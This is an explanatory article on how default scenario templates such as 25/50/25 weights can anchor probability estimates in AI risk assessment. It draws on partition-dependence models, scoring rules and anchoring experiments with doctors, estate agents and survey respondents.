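# Anchoring on default probability templates in scenario-based AI risk assessment

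## What a scenario template is and how it can supply a number

In a scenario-based assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) risk, an analyst describes a few possible futures and assigns a probability to each. Government offices, research institutes and forecasting organisations write AI scenarios, and language models now draft some of the reference pages where these probabilities appear. The layout varies little. It is a short list of named futures, each with a percentage and sometimes a range around it. Analysts often choose this layout before judging any evidence, so the layout may determine part of what they report.

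The following table is invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 25% | 5–45% |
| Base case | 50% | 30–70% |
| Pessimistic | 25% | 5–45% |

The table's numbers could have come from an analyst who spent a month on the evidence about AI progress, from a team that averaged the answers of fifty experts, or from someone who opened last year's report, kept the three rows and typed in the weights that three rows usually get. A reader who has only the table cannot tell which.

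Real surveys can produce figures close to 25/50/25. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and the public, published the first results of a monthly survey on AI. The average expert gave 28% to "slow" progress by 2030 and 23% to "rapid" progress, which leaves 49% for the "moderate" scenario in between. The experts were forecasting how the survey's own panel would classify the state of AI at the end of 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey's white paper, the middle half of the forecasts for rapid progress ranges from 10% to 30%. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree can therefore give nearly the same split as a uniform template, so a tidy table doesn't prove that its numbers were chosen without thought.

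A *scenario* is a description of one possible future. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios and governance, defines it more exactly as a combination of parameters set to particular values, often with a story attached. One parameter might be the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full span of human cognitive abilities), and its value might be "about five years". A *stated probability* is the number someone writes down for how likely a scenario is. It can differ from what the writer believes, and the writer may have no particular belief. *Elicitation* is the procedure that turns a judgement into a stated probability, such as an interview or a survey question. A *partition* is the way a list divides the possible futures into separate outcomes. An *anchor* is a number that someone sees before making a judgement and that shifts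 the judgement towards it.

A *range* is harder to interpret because writers use it for different things. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents for 10th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as economic growth. Each respondent gave a low value that they thought the truth had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. That range expresses one person's uncertainty, whereas the span from 10% to 30% in the expert panel expresses disagreement between people. The 5–45% in the invented table could mean either, or only that its author felt unsure, and nobody can check it without a definition.

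### What the form fixes in advance

A *scenario template* is a preset form for describing possible futures. An analyst who adopts one inherits the number of scenarios, their names and order, the central values usually entered for them, and the width of the ranges.

Practical limits tend to set the number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that identified 14 parameters with 47 possible values between them. These combine into more than 15 million scenarios, from which the researchers extracted four. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also has four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, expected about ten to be enough and wanted to avoid overwhelming its readers. That is a sensible reason to stop at ten, but it isn't evidence of how many ways AI could develop.

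The names and order of scenarios matter because people may respond to the name instead of the description. The survey by Karger and colleagues used three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced human a day. A respondent who expected less progress than that still had "slow" as the nearest choice, and a respondent in a hurry could take "moderate" as a hint that most of the probability belongs there. The researchers anticipated some of this and told respondents that reasonable people might disagree with their idea of slow, moderate and rapid.

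Analysts get typical central values from a worked example, a previous edition or habit. Decision analysts also legitimately use the 25/50/25 pattern to approximate a continuous range of outcomes, so its presence is only weak evidence that an analyst anchored on a template.

A *default range* is one whose width comes from habit or from the form. Every range in the invented table extends 20 points either side of its central value. Under the same rule, the range for a scenario at 10% would start at minus 10%, so the writer would have to trim it. The spread of real people's answers varies much more. Among the AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, the middle half of the probabilities for slow progress ran from 16.5% to 60%. Among superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy on scored questions about the near future), the middle half of the probabilities for rapid progress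 covered only ten points. These spreads measure disagreement between people, so they don't directly measure one analyst's uncertainty. Still, identical widths in every row would be strange if someone had judged each row separately.

### Three routes from the form to the page

*Anchoring* is the most familiar way a template can supply a number. An analyst sees 25% in a sample row, considers the evidence, and moves away from 25%, but less far than the evidence warrants. The analyst does make a judgement, and the evidence has some influence on it, but the same analyst with the same evidence would have written a lower number if the sample row had shown 10%.

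*Spreading probability evenly* can supply a number even when the template shows none. An analyst who has little idea how to choose between three rows may start with one third for each and adjust. This starting point, 1/K for each of K listed outcomes, is called the *ignorance prior*. If an editor splits the pessimistic row into "misuse" and "loss of control", the starting point becomes 25% for each of four rows, and bad outcomes together start at 50% instead of 33%, although nothing in the world has changed. The tendency of stated probabilities to shift with the list in this way is called *partition dependence*. The 25/50/25 pattern is an even split of four rows with the middle two merged.

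A writer *copying a house style* makes no estimate, but fills in the template's probabilities as earlier pages did or as a style guide suggests. This matters most for AI-written compilations such as the Longterm Wiki, a reference work on AI risk whose pages are largely drafted by language models under a style guide. The expected sign is the same set of probabilities on unrelated subjects.

The routes call for different tests and remedies. Changing the sample number while keeping the list fixed tests for anchoring, and splitting or merging rows without showing a sample number tests for even spreading. A warning about bias or a better list would do little to fix a copied figure, because there is no underlying judgement to correct. The routes can also overlap in practice, since one writer may copy the filled-in example in a style guide while another anchors on it.

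### Stories without probabilities

Many people who write scenarios would object to the percentage column. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario writing to Herman Kahn, who wrote hypothetical paths to nuclear war in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn wanted to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to different outcomes, and he didn't need probabilities for that. Pierre Wack took the same view at the oil company Shell in the 1970s. He distrusted the statistical forecasts that corporate planners relied on, and thought a percentage would make a scenario look like another such forecast.

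Wack's successors gave further reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. A number implies more precision than anyone has. Teams can usually agree on a set of plausible scenarios but rarely on how likely each one is. An unlikely scenario may also deserve the most attention, because it poses the largest threat or offers the largest opportunity. Practitioners therefore advised planners to treat all scenarios as equally likely, so that they would prepare for each one.

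The best-known AI scenario sets mostly follow this tradition. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* consists of five stories with two endings each. Policymakers can use them to test how a policy would fare in each future and look for one that holds up across them. The Centre listed 25 parameters, cut them to nine, and treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then sorted the rest into about ten groups. It considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take every path seriously. The study does include numbers, such as training compute growing by a factor of 2.5 a year in the Plateau story and 3.5 in Take-off, but these illustrate the stories and are not forecasts.

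The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities does not help.

Convergence Analysis is less strict. It recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, arguing that neither AI experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. But it grants that few strategies will work in every scenario, so someone must decide which scenarios are more likely. When it launched as an institute, it listed the likelihood of scenarios among the things it planned to study.

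Some scenario planners have always assigned probabilities. At General Electric, Ian Wilson's team put intuitive probabilities on four futures for the American consumer market. The Battelle Memorial Institute, where Millett worked, calculated them. Its analysts chose up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible states, and assigned every state a starting probability. Experts then judged how much more or less likely each state would make every other state, and a program used those judgements to adjust the probabilities and count which combinations came out most often. The starting probabilities still came from somebody's judgement, so a default could enter there as well, though an outsider could at least see where.

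Millett's main argument for numbers is that executives weight scenarios even when no probabilities are given. They gravitate towards the scenario that suits their company's culture or their hopes, and a stated probability makes them defend that preference. This seems right, but his support for it is his own experience of more than 100 projects, and he does not compare the later accuracy of plans made with and without probabilities.

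### Why risk assessment needs the weights

Someone who has to compare dangers cannot stop at stories. To judge whether AI deserves more money than pandemics, or whether a safety measure is worth its cost, an assessor needs an overall probability of harm, and scenarios contribute to it through a weighted sum:

P(harm) = P(S₁) × P(harm | S₁) + … + P(Sₖ) × P(harm | Sₖ)

Here S₁ to Sₖ are the scenarios, and P(harm | S₁) is the probability of harm if S₁ occurs. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% under slow AI progress, 5% under moderate progress and 20% under rapid progress (these figures are made up). With the default weights of 25/50/25, the total risk is 7.75%. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave average weights of 38.6% to slow, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid progress, which bring the total to about 5.6%. The estimate is about two fifths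 higher with the default weights, although the chance of catastrophe within each scenario is the same.

Experts sometimes disagree more about what would happen in a scenario than about how much weight it should get. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expected it to arrive. A default in the conditional column could distort an assessment as much as a default in the weights.

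AI forecasting projects now collect both kinds of number. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration of AI progress would be, given various hypothetical test results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute started instead with scenarios. They wrote four possible states of the world in 2030 and combined them with probabilistic forecasts.

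### Putting weights on a set of stories

Adding percentages to scenarios written for testing plans causes problems. Weights that sum to 100% make sense only if exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios can overlap, that the world could move from one to another, and that the list is not exhaustive. The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so a weight on one of them would at best be a probability conditional on the government not intervening.

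Gaps in a set of scenarios are just as much of a problem. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because misuse matters more for policy, and it said it did not consider the omitted case unlikely. Anyone who spreads 100% over the published scenarios therefore adds the omitted case's probability to the others, including those that feature misuse.

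Detail also makes a scenario less probable. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows one path from current systems to AI that improves itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the sceptics' objection to such work, that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. This doesn't make the story less useful to a planner, since a vivid path can expose a weak policy even if events never follow it. But in a probability table, 25% would usually be far too high for such a story if it is taken literally.

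Survey designers can remove overlaps and gaps between scenarios by asking which one is the best overall match, as Karger and colleagues did for the state of AI in 2030. Every possible world has a nearest match, so the weights can properly sum to one. The researchers checked that they did, and contacted respondents whose answers failed. But a weight now means "closer to this description than to the other two", so its proper size depends on what the other two describe. Checking the sum also doesn't catch a default. The invented table is *coherent*, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability, but so is a table with one third in every row. Planners advise treating all scenarios as equally likely when preparing for them, and an assessor who carries that advice over to estimating probabilities ends up with the ignorance prior.

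Two comparisons could, in principle, show whether the number reported in such a table depends on evidence about AI or on the form. If analysts receive the same form with different evidence, their numbers should change. If they receive the same evidence but the form has a different sample value or a longer list of outcomes, the probability of any outcome whose meaning has not changed should stay the same.

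## Theory: when a preset number is informative

One equation describes both comparisons. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled a stated probability as a mixture of the person's underlying judgement and an even split over the listed outcomes. If the underlying judgement matches the evidence, the model is:

stated probability = w × (probability the evidence supports) + (1 − w) × 1/K

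Here K is the number of listed outcomes and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the evidence. The list has no influence when w = 1, and every outcome gets the ignorance prior when w = 0.

Suppose the evidence supports a 4% chance of some catastrophe, and w is 0.7. The evidence then contributes 0.7 × 4%, or 2.8 percentage points, to the estimate, however long the list is, and the form contributes the rest.

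| Listed outcomes | Points from the evidence | Points from the even split | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8% |

With two outcomes, the stated risk is more than four times too high. With three, every outcome gets a probability between 10% and 80%, whatever the evidence. The stated risk also changes little in response to new evidence. If new evidence doubled the risk from 4% to 8%, the three-outcome figure would rise only from 12.8% to 15.6%.

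Increasing the number of outcomes from two to ten reduces the distortion here only because 10% is closer than 50% to the 4% that the evidence supports. With fifty outcomes, the same analyst would write 3.4%, which is too low. The distortion disappears only when the evidence supports 1/K, and a catastrophe in a short list is usually far less likely than that.

The leading explanation is insufficient adjustment. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest that people start from an even split and stop adjusting too soon. They found that the bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but that even top decision analysts showed it. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, found that the bias depended more on context than expected.

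An analyst who chooses an even split to be neutral still expresses a definite opinion about how likely each outcome is, and may not hold that opinion. Writing one third in each of three rows implies that the pessimistic outcome is half as likely as its absence. Writing one quarter in each of four rows implies that it is one third as likely. The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any probability distribution deserves the name "ignorance prior". Probabilities over a complete list must add up to one, so they cannot express ignorance about every outcome at once.

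Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, added two anchors to the model, both arising from a respondent's answers to earlier questions. A template's sample figure could be added to the equation as an extra term in the same way. Suppose the evidence gets a weight of 0.6, the even split 0.2, and a sample figure of 25% the remaining 0.2. In a three-row table, the 4% risk then comes out at 14.1%, or at 11.1% if the sample figure is 10%. Prava and colleagues found that anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design, and that its size could depend on the order of the questions and on whether they shared a page.

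### Working back to the judgement

A reader who knew w could undo the distortion by subtracting (1 − w)/K from the stated probability and dividing the result by w. That turns 12.8% back into 4%. But a small error in w changes the result a lot. Assuming 0.8 would give 7.7%, and assuming 0.6 would give a negative probability.

A reader can't infer w from a single table either. An analyst who believes in 25/50/25 and reports it faithfully produces the same table as one who is certain of the base case but has a w of only 0.25. For the second analyst, the even split puts 25 points in every row, and the analyst's own judgement adds the remaining 25 to the base case.

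Several overlapping questions can separate the two. Suppose the evidence supports these probabilities for when AI will reach a milestone: 10% before 2030, 30% in 2030–34, 20% in 2035–39, and 40% in 2040 or later. An analyst with w = 0.7 answers yes/no questions, so K is 2 and every answer includes 15 points from the even split. The analyst answers 22% for "before 2030", 43% for "before 2035" and 57% for "before 2040".

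Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 21% for 2030–34. The 15 points appear in both answers and cancel, leaving exactly 0.7 × 30%. The same method gives 14% for 2035–39. These two results add up to 35%, which is the difference between the first and third answers. Direct questions about the same periods would produce 36% and 29%, which add up to 65%, but a direct question about the two periods together would produce only 50%. Clemen and Ulu call this property *interior additivity*. Probabilities obtained by subtraction add up properly for intervals inside the range, even when direct answers don't.

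To calculate differences for the two outer intervals, we also ask the analyst how likely the milestone is to fall outside 2030–39, and the analyst says 50%. Subtracting the 43% for "2040 or later" leaves 7% for "before 2030", and subtracting the 22% for "before 2030" leaves 28% for "2040 or later". The four differences, 7%, 21%, 14% and 28%, total 70%, so w is 0.7. Dividing each difference by 0.7 recovers the original judgement. Clemen and Ulu reported preliminary evidence that a correction based on interior additivity reduces partition dependence.

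The arithmetic works only if w stays the same from question to question, and results in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) suggest that it may not. In Suleymanov's rival model, a person raises each probability to a power λ and rescales the results to total 100%. A λ near zero makes the answers almost even, and a λ above one exaggerates the differences between outcomes. Suleymanov fitted the model to students' probabilities for the number of heads in ten coin flips. The best λ was 0.70 for yes/no questions, 0.05 for a list of three outcomes and 2.17 for a list of five. A correction estimated on one form could therefore make the numbers from another form worse. A single λ did fit the yes/no questions well, which is mildly encouraging for the subtraction method because it uses only such questions.

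The choice of formula matters most for rare events. With two outcomes and λ = 0.7, the 4% risk becomes 9.8% in Suleymanov's model and 17.8% in the linear model. A risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 0.16% in Suleymanov's model and 15% in the linear one. The list raises small risks in both models, but for the 1 in 10,000 risk, the linear model's result is more than 90 times as high as Suleymanov's.

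### Where 25/50/25 comes from

Decision analysts have a sound use for 25/50/25 that doesn't involve scenarios. A quantity such as the oil in a field can take any value in a wide range, which makes calculations awkward. Analysts often replace the distribution with three points, usually its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Weights of 25/50/25 give the three points roughly the same average and spread as the original distribution.

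Suppose an analyst's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the cost of training the largest AI model of 2030 are $2 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion (invented figures). Weighting these 25/50/25 gives an average cost of $8 billion, and weighting them 30/40/30 gives $8.6 billion.

The 25% is the weight of the whole bottom quarter of the distribution, which the single figure of $2 billion represents. It is not the chance that the cost will be exactly $2 billion, or the chance that it will be lower, which is 10% by definition. In a normal distribution, the average of the bottom quarter lies at about the 10th percentile, so the shortcut works well there.

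Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, trace the history of these weights. Roy Swanson proposed 30/40/30 in an internal Exxon memo in 1972, as a way to approximate the average of a skewed distribution common in oil exploration. The 25/50/25 version comes from a 1990 decision analysis text by McNamee and Celona, who cautioned that it was only a first approximation. Other percentiles need other weights:

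| Shortcut | Percentiles | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| McNamee–Celona | 10th, 50th, 90th | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Extended Swanson–Megill | 10th, 50th, 90th | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| Extended Pearson–Tukey | 5th, 50th, 95th | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% |
| Zaino–D'Errico "Improved" | 4.2th, 50th, 95.8th | 16.7%, 66.7%, 16.7% |

Hammond and Bickel tested these shortcuts on about 2,800 differently shaped distributions. The 25/50/25 weights did well for the normal distribution, but their errors grew quickly with skew. On average, these weights understated the variance, a measure of spread, by about 20% for hump-shaped distributions with limits at both ends and by about 30% for those with an unlimited tail. None of the four shortcuts was suitable for U-shaped distributions, where most of the probability lies at the two extremes. Someone who expects AI to turn out either very well or very badly has roughly this kind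 of distribution.

Most sets of AI scenarios have no percentiles. To place "optimistic", "base case" and "pessimistic" at percentiles, an analyst would first have to choose a quantity that ranks possible futures, such as economic growth or deaths caused by AI. A different quantity could produce a different order, since a future with very fast growth might also have the most deaths. If nobody has chosen a quantity and located the scenarios on its distribution, there is no distribution for the 25/50/25 weights to approximate.

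Some commercial forecasters start from the probability distribution and fit scenarios to it. Moody's Analytics' *Economic Scenarios for IFRS9*, a service for banks that must estimate future loan losses, ties each scenario to a percentile that the customer defines. One set has a stronger rebound at the 10th percentile, a baseline at the 50th and a moderate recession at the 90th. For its *economic scenarios*, Capital Economics similarly has the client set a percentile for each scenario, then adapts the narrative to it. An AI analyst who writes three vivid stories and then adds weights works in the opposite order.

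Well-placed scenarios can still miss a catastrophe. Suppose disaster is possible only in the most extreme 5% of futures, where its chance is one half. The true risk is 2.5%, but a weighted sum over the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles gives zero because disaster is impossible at all three points. The weighted sum was meant for averages of quantities that change smoothly, so an assessor of rare disasters must assess the tail separately.

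### What a symmetric range assumes

A default range extends the same number of percentage points on both sides, but equal steps in percentage points don't correspond to equally strong evidence. The *odds* of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies odds. If an observation is twice as likely when the outcome occurs as when it doesn't, it doubles the odds, whatever they were before.

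Near the middle of the scale, a range that is symmetric in percentage points is also nearly symmetric in odds. A range of 25–65% around 45% allows the odds to fall by a factor of 2.5 or rise by a factor of 2.3. Around 15%, a range of 5–25% allows the odds to fall by a factor of 3.4 but rise by a factor of only 1.9. Allowing them to rise by 3.4 as well would extend the range to about 5–37%. An analyst might have good reasons to expect a larger surprise on the low side, but a default width isn't one of them.

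For rare events, a margin of error in percentage points leaves out most of what an assessor needs to know. An estimate of 1%, give or take one point, covers everything from zero to 2%. That range includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million, although the first is 5,000 times the second and might justify a very different budget. Its upper end is only double the estimate. A range of 0.01% to 5% would be more informative, even though it is wider.

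The central value also needs a definition when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. An analyst who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10% should use their average, about 5%, to calculate expected losses. The midpoint in log-odds is about 1%. Either could appear in a table as the "central estimate", and the choice would change the expected loss fivefold.

Asking for a range also does not prevent the list from influencing the answer. Smithson and Segale, in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, found partition dependence even when people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

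### Measuring information

A reader who asks how much information a stated probability carries might mean how far it departs from what the template would have produced anyway, or how much closer it brings them to the truth.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the departure. It starts from surprise: an outcome with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p), in units called bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an outcome with a chance of 1 in 8 carries 3 bits. Now imagine a reader who relies on the template while the outcomes really occur with the reported probabilities. Rare outcomes in the template would turn up too often or too seldom, and the reader's average surprise would be higher than necessary. The divergence is that excess. If the report gives the outcomes probabilities r₁ to rₖ and the template gives t₁ to tₖ, then:

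D(r‖t) = r₁ log₂(r₁/t₁) + … + rₖ log₂(rₖ/tₖ)

It equals zero only when the two sets of numbers are identical. Several sets of weights for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress show what it can and cannot detect:

| Source of the weights | Slow / moderate / rapid | Divergence from 25/50/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the expert panel | 28 / 49 / 23 | 0.004 bits |
| Even split | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.08 bits |
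| Average of the surveyed economists | 39 / 47 / 14 | 0.09 bits |
| Numbers invented for this example | 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.97 bits |

The expert panel's averages are almost identical to this template, though nobody copied them from one. The economists' averages are about as far from it as an even split, which requires no judgement. The invented weights are furthest from it and contain no insight.

Finding out whether a departure from the preset number is an improvement requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. The *Brier score* for a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 if the event does not happen and 0.7225 if it does. The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly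 what they believe.

If an event's true probability is 5%, a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475 and a forecast of 15% has 0.0575. The error adds 0.01, the square of the ten-point gap. A template's 25% would add 0.04, so an analyst who moved from 25% to 15% avoided three quarters of the added loss. An analyst who moved just as far the other way, to 35%, would add 0.09. On this second definition, a report carries information if it scores better than the template, and a large move away from the template can score worse than keeping it.

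A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the true chance of each event is 5%, it would take about 76 independent questions for the average advantage of a 5% forecast over a 15% forecast to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. No such series of questions can exist for human extinction.

The Brier score is also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected penalty, less than a hundredth of what saying 15% adds when the truth is 5%. The logarithmic score, another proper score, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this score, an error raises the expected penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from the forecast, which is about 0.02 bits for the 0.1% forecast and 0.07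 for the 15% forecast. An assessor of rare catastrophes should prefer the logarithmic score, since a tenfold error in a small probability can matter more than a ten-point error in the middle of the scale.

### Five checks for a reader

A reader who has only a finished table can still ask a few questions about it.

1. Do the numbers add up? If exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the total should be 100%. A wrong total means that the numbers are not coherent probabilities, but it doesn't show that someone copied them. In the linear model with w = 0.7, an analyst who judged five outcomes in separate yes/no questions would reach a total of 145%.

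2. Do they vary with the subject? Identical weights on two pages may be a coincidence. Identical weights on twenty pages about unrelated risks are hard to explain by evidence, and suggest a house style.

3. Do they survive a different partition? Splitting a row into two should leave the combined probability of its parts unchanged. In the linear model, the 4% catastrophe gets 12.8% as one row of three, but its two halves together get 17.8% in a table of four. Readers can rarely rerun an assessment, though they can sometimes find the same author dividing the same risk differently elsewhere.

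4. Can a reader derive them from the stated inputs? Where a page gives both scenario weights and the chance of harm in each scenario, multiplying and adding should reproduce its total risk. If they don't, the total came from somewhere else. If they do, the inputs may still be defaults, so they need the same checks.

5. Has anyone scored similar numbers? A good record on many resolved questions is the most direct evidence that a forecaster or a method adds something to the template. It counts for most when those questions resemble the new one in subject, time span and rarity. A record on next year's AI benchmarks therefore offers only weak support for a probability of catastrophe by 2100.

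## Experiments on people: seeing a number before judging

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

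The two anchors were 55 points apart and the typical answers were 20 points apart, so each extra point on the wheel moved the typical answer by about 0.36 points. If a template's sample figure worked the same way, its weight in the linear model would be about 0.36.

Researchers have also found anchoring in professionals, and in people judging the chance of a disaster. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, surveyed 191 family doctors in Iowa about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath. Her test results gave mixed evidence of a pulmonary embolism, a potentially lethal lung condition. Half the doctors first judged whether the chance of an embolism was above or below 1%, and the other half did the same with 90%. The doctors then gave their own estimates, which averaged 23% in the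 1% group and 53% in the 90% group. Telling some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers did not reduce the effect. In a companion experiment, HIV-positive patients estimated the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke, and the same two anchors produced averages of 43% and 64%.

In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the psychologist Scott Plous reports experiments on a subject much closer to AI catastrophe. Between 1985 and 1987, he asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those who first considered a 1% chance gave lower estimates than people who saw no anchor, and those who first considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Respondents' familiarity with nuclear issues and their concern about war did not seem to matter.

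Plous also recounts an experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, who let estate agents tour a house in Arizona and gave them a ten-page information packet. Only the listing price differed between packets. Agents who saw a higher listing price valued the house more highly, though only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

| Who judged what | Low anchor → answer | High anchor → answer | Shift per unit of anchor |
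|---|---|---|---|
| Participants: African share of UN members | 10% → 25% | 65% → 45% | 0.36 |
| Doctors: chance of an embolism | 1% → 23% | 90% → 53% | 0.34 |
| Patients: chance of HIV infection | 1% → 43% | 90% → 64% | 0.24 |
| Estate agents: value of the house | $119,900 → $114,204 | $149,900 → $128,754 | 0.49 |

These ratios may not hold for every anchor. Plous reports that the effect grows with the distance between the anchor and the person's own estimate, then levels off. Absurd anchors, such as a price of $7,128.53 for an average textbook, had about as much effect as plausible ones. A more moderate sample figure could therefore have a larger effect per percentage point than the 90% the doctors saw, although its total effect would be smaller.

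### The average effect and its exceptions

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. It reports an average effect of 0.825 in Hedges' g, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. *Hedges' g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a g of 0.825 means the high-anchor group's average is 16.5 points higher. If each group's answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72% of the time.

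The effect stays large after a correction for publication bias, journals' tendency to favor positive results. But its size varies widely between experiments. About 94% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one setting.

Incidental numbers, which people see but never compare with the quantity they are judging, have little or no effect. A page number near a probability question would be an example. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues support this conclusion. The meta-analysis also found weaker effects when the anchor measured something else, such as a length before a judgement of price, or when people knew it was random. Effects were also smaller when people had incentives for accuracy or when researchers tried to debias them.

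A meta-analysis compares experiments that differ in many ways, so it can't easily show which difference mattered. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested several such differences directly in one preregistered study of 1,968 people. Mental distraction and more extreme anchors increased anchoring. Debiasing and less informative anchors reduced it, and people who felt they knew the subject were less susceptible. Incentives had little or no effect, which agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's original result. On incentives, this direct test deserves more weight than the pattern across older studies.

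A page break between the anchor and the question also made little difference. Prava and colleagues did find a page-layout effect, but it concerned respondents' own earlier answers. Moving the worked example to the previous page probably isn't enough to prevent anchoring on a number supplied by someone else.

### Competing explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by insufficient adjustment, and Fox and Clemen later explained the bias toward equal probabilities the same way. Suppose two analysts both consider anything from 5% to 15% plausible for some catastrophe. One starts from a prefilled 25% and adjusts down to 15%, while the other starts from 1% and adjusts up to 5%. If this explanation is right, a prefilled table will leave answers at the edge of the analyst's plausible range closest to the printed number, and analysts in a hurry will stay closer to that number.

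Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction about time in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that each was longer or shorter than a given figure, which was about half or twice the true length. High figures raised the estimates by an average of 1,567 km, but a two-minute limit on the task did not significantly increase the effect. The other three studies found no effect of time either. The researchers concluded that people do not simply move in one direction from the anchor until they run out of time.

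They still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation, perhaps one in which people adjust too far and then move back. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another variant, in which people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. The experimenters used the last digit of participants' phone numbers to change how extreme an adjustment looked, and this openly random cue affected the estimates. A template that prints "25%, range 5–45%" might have a similar effect. An analyst who wants to write 2% must go outside the printed range and may hesitate to do so, even if the range isn't based on evidence.

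Selective recall is a rival explanation. An analyst deciding whether 25% could be right thinks of reasons why it might be, and still has those reasons in mind when writing the final number. If so, a prefilled table should change the written justification as well as the percentage. A high figure in the pessimistic row would lead the analyst to list more dangers, and deleting the figure after the analyst had considered it would not undo the effect.

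The evidence for this account has weakened. If the account is right, people who have just compared the average price of a car with a high figure should recognise words connected with expensive cars more quickly. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce that kind of result. However, Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found conditions in which anchoring disappeared because the final question would have brought the same information to mind anyway. An account based only on the number would have trouble explaining this finding.

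A third explanation is that an anchor changes how people use the percentage scale while their beliefs stay the same. After someone has thought about 90%, 20% seems small, so they may write 30% for a fairly unlikely event that they would otherwise have put at 20%. In a prefilled table, the analyst's percentages would then shift, but their verbal description and preferred policy would not. Each new percentage should also reset the scale, so the row just completed should affect the next estimate more than a sample figure several rows back.

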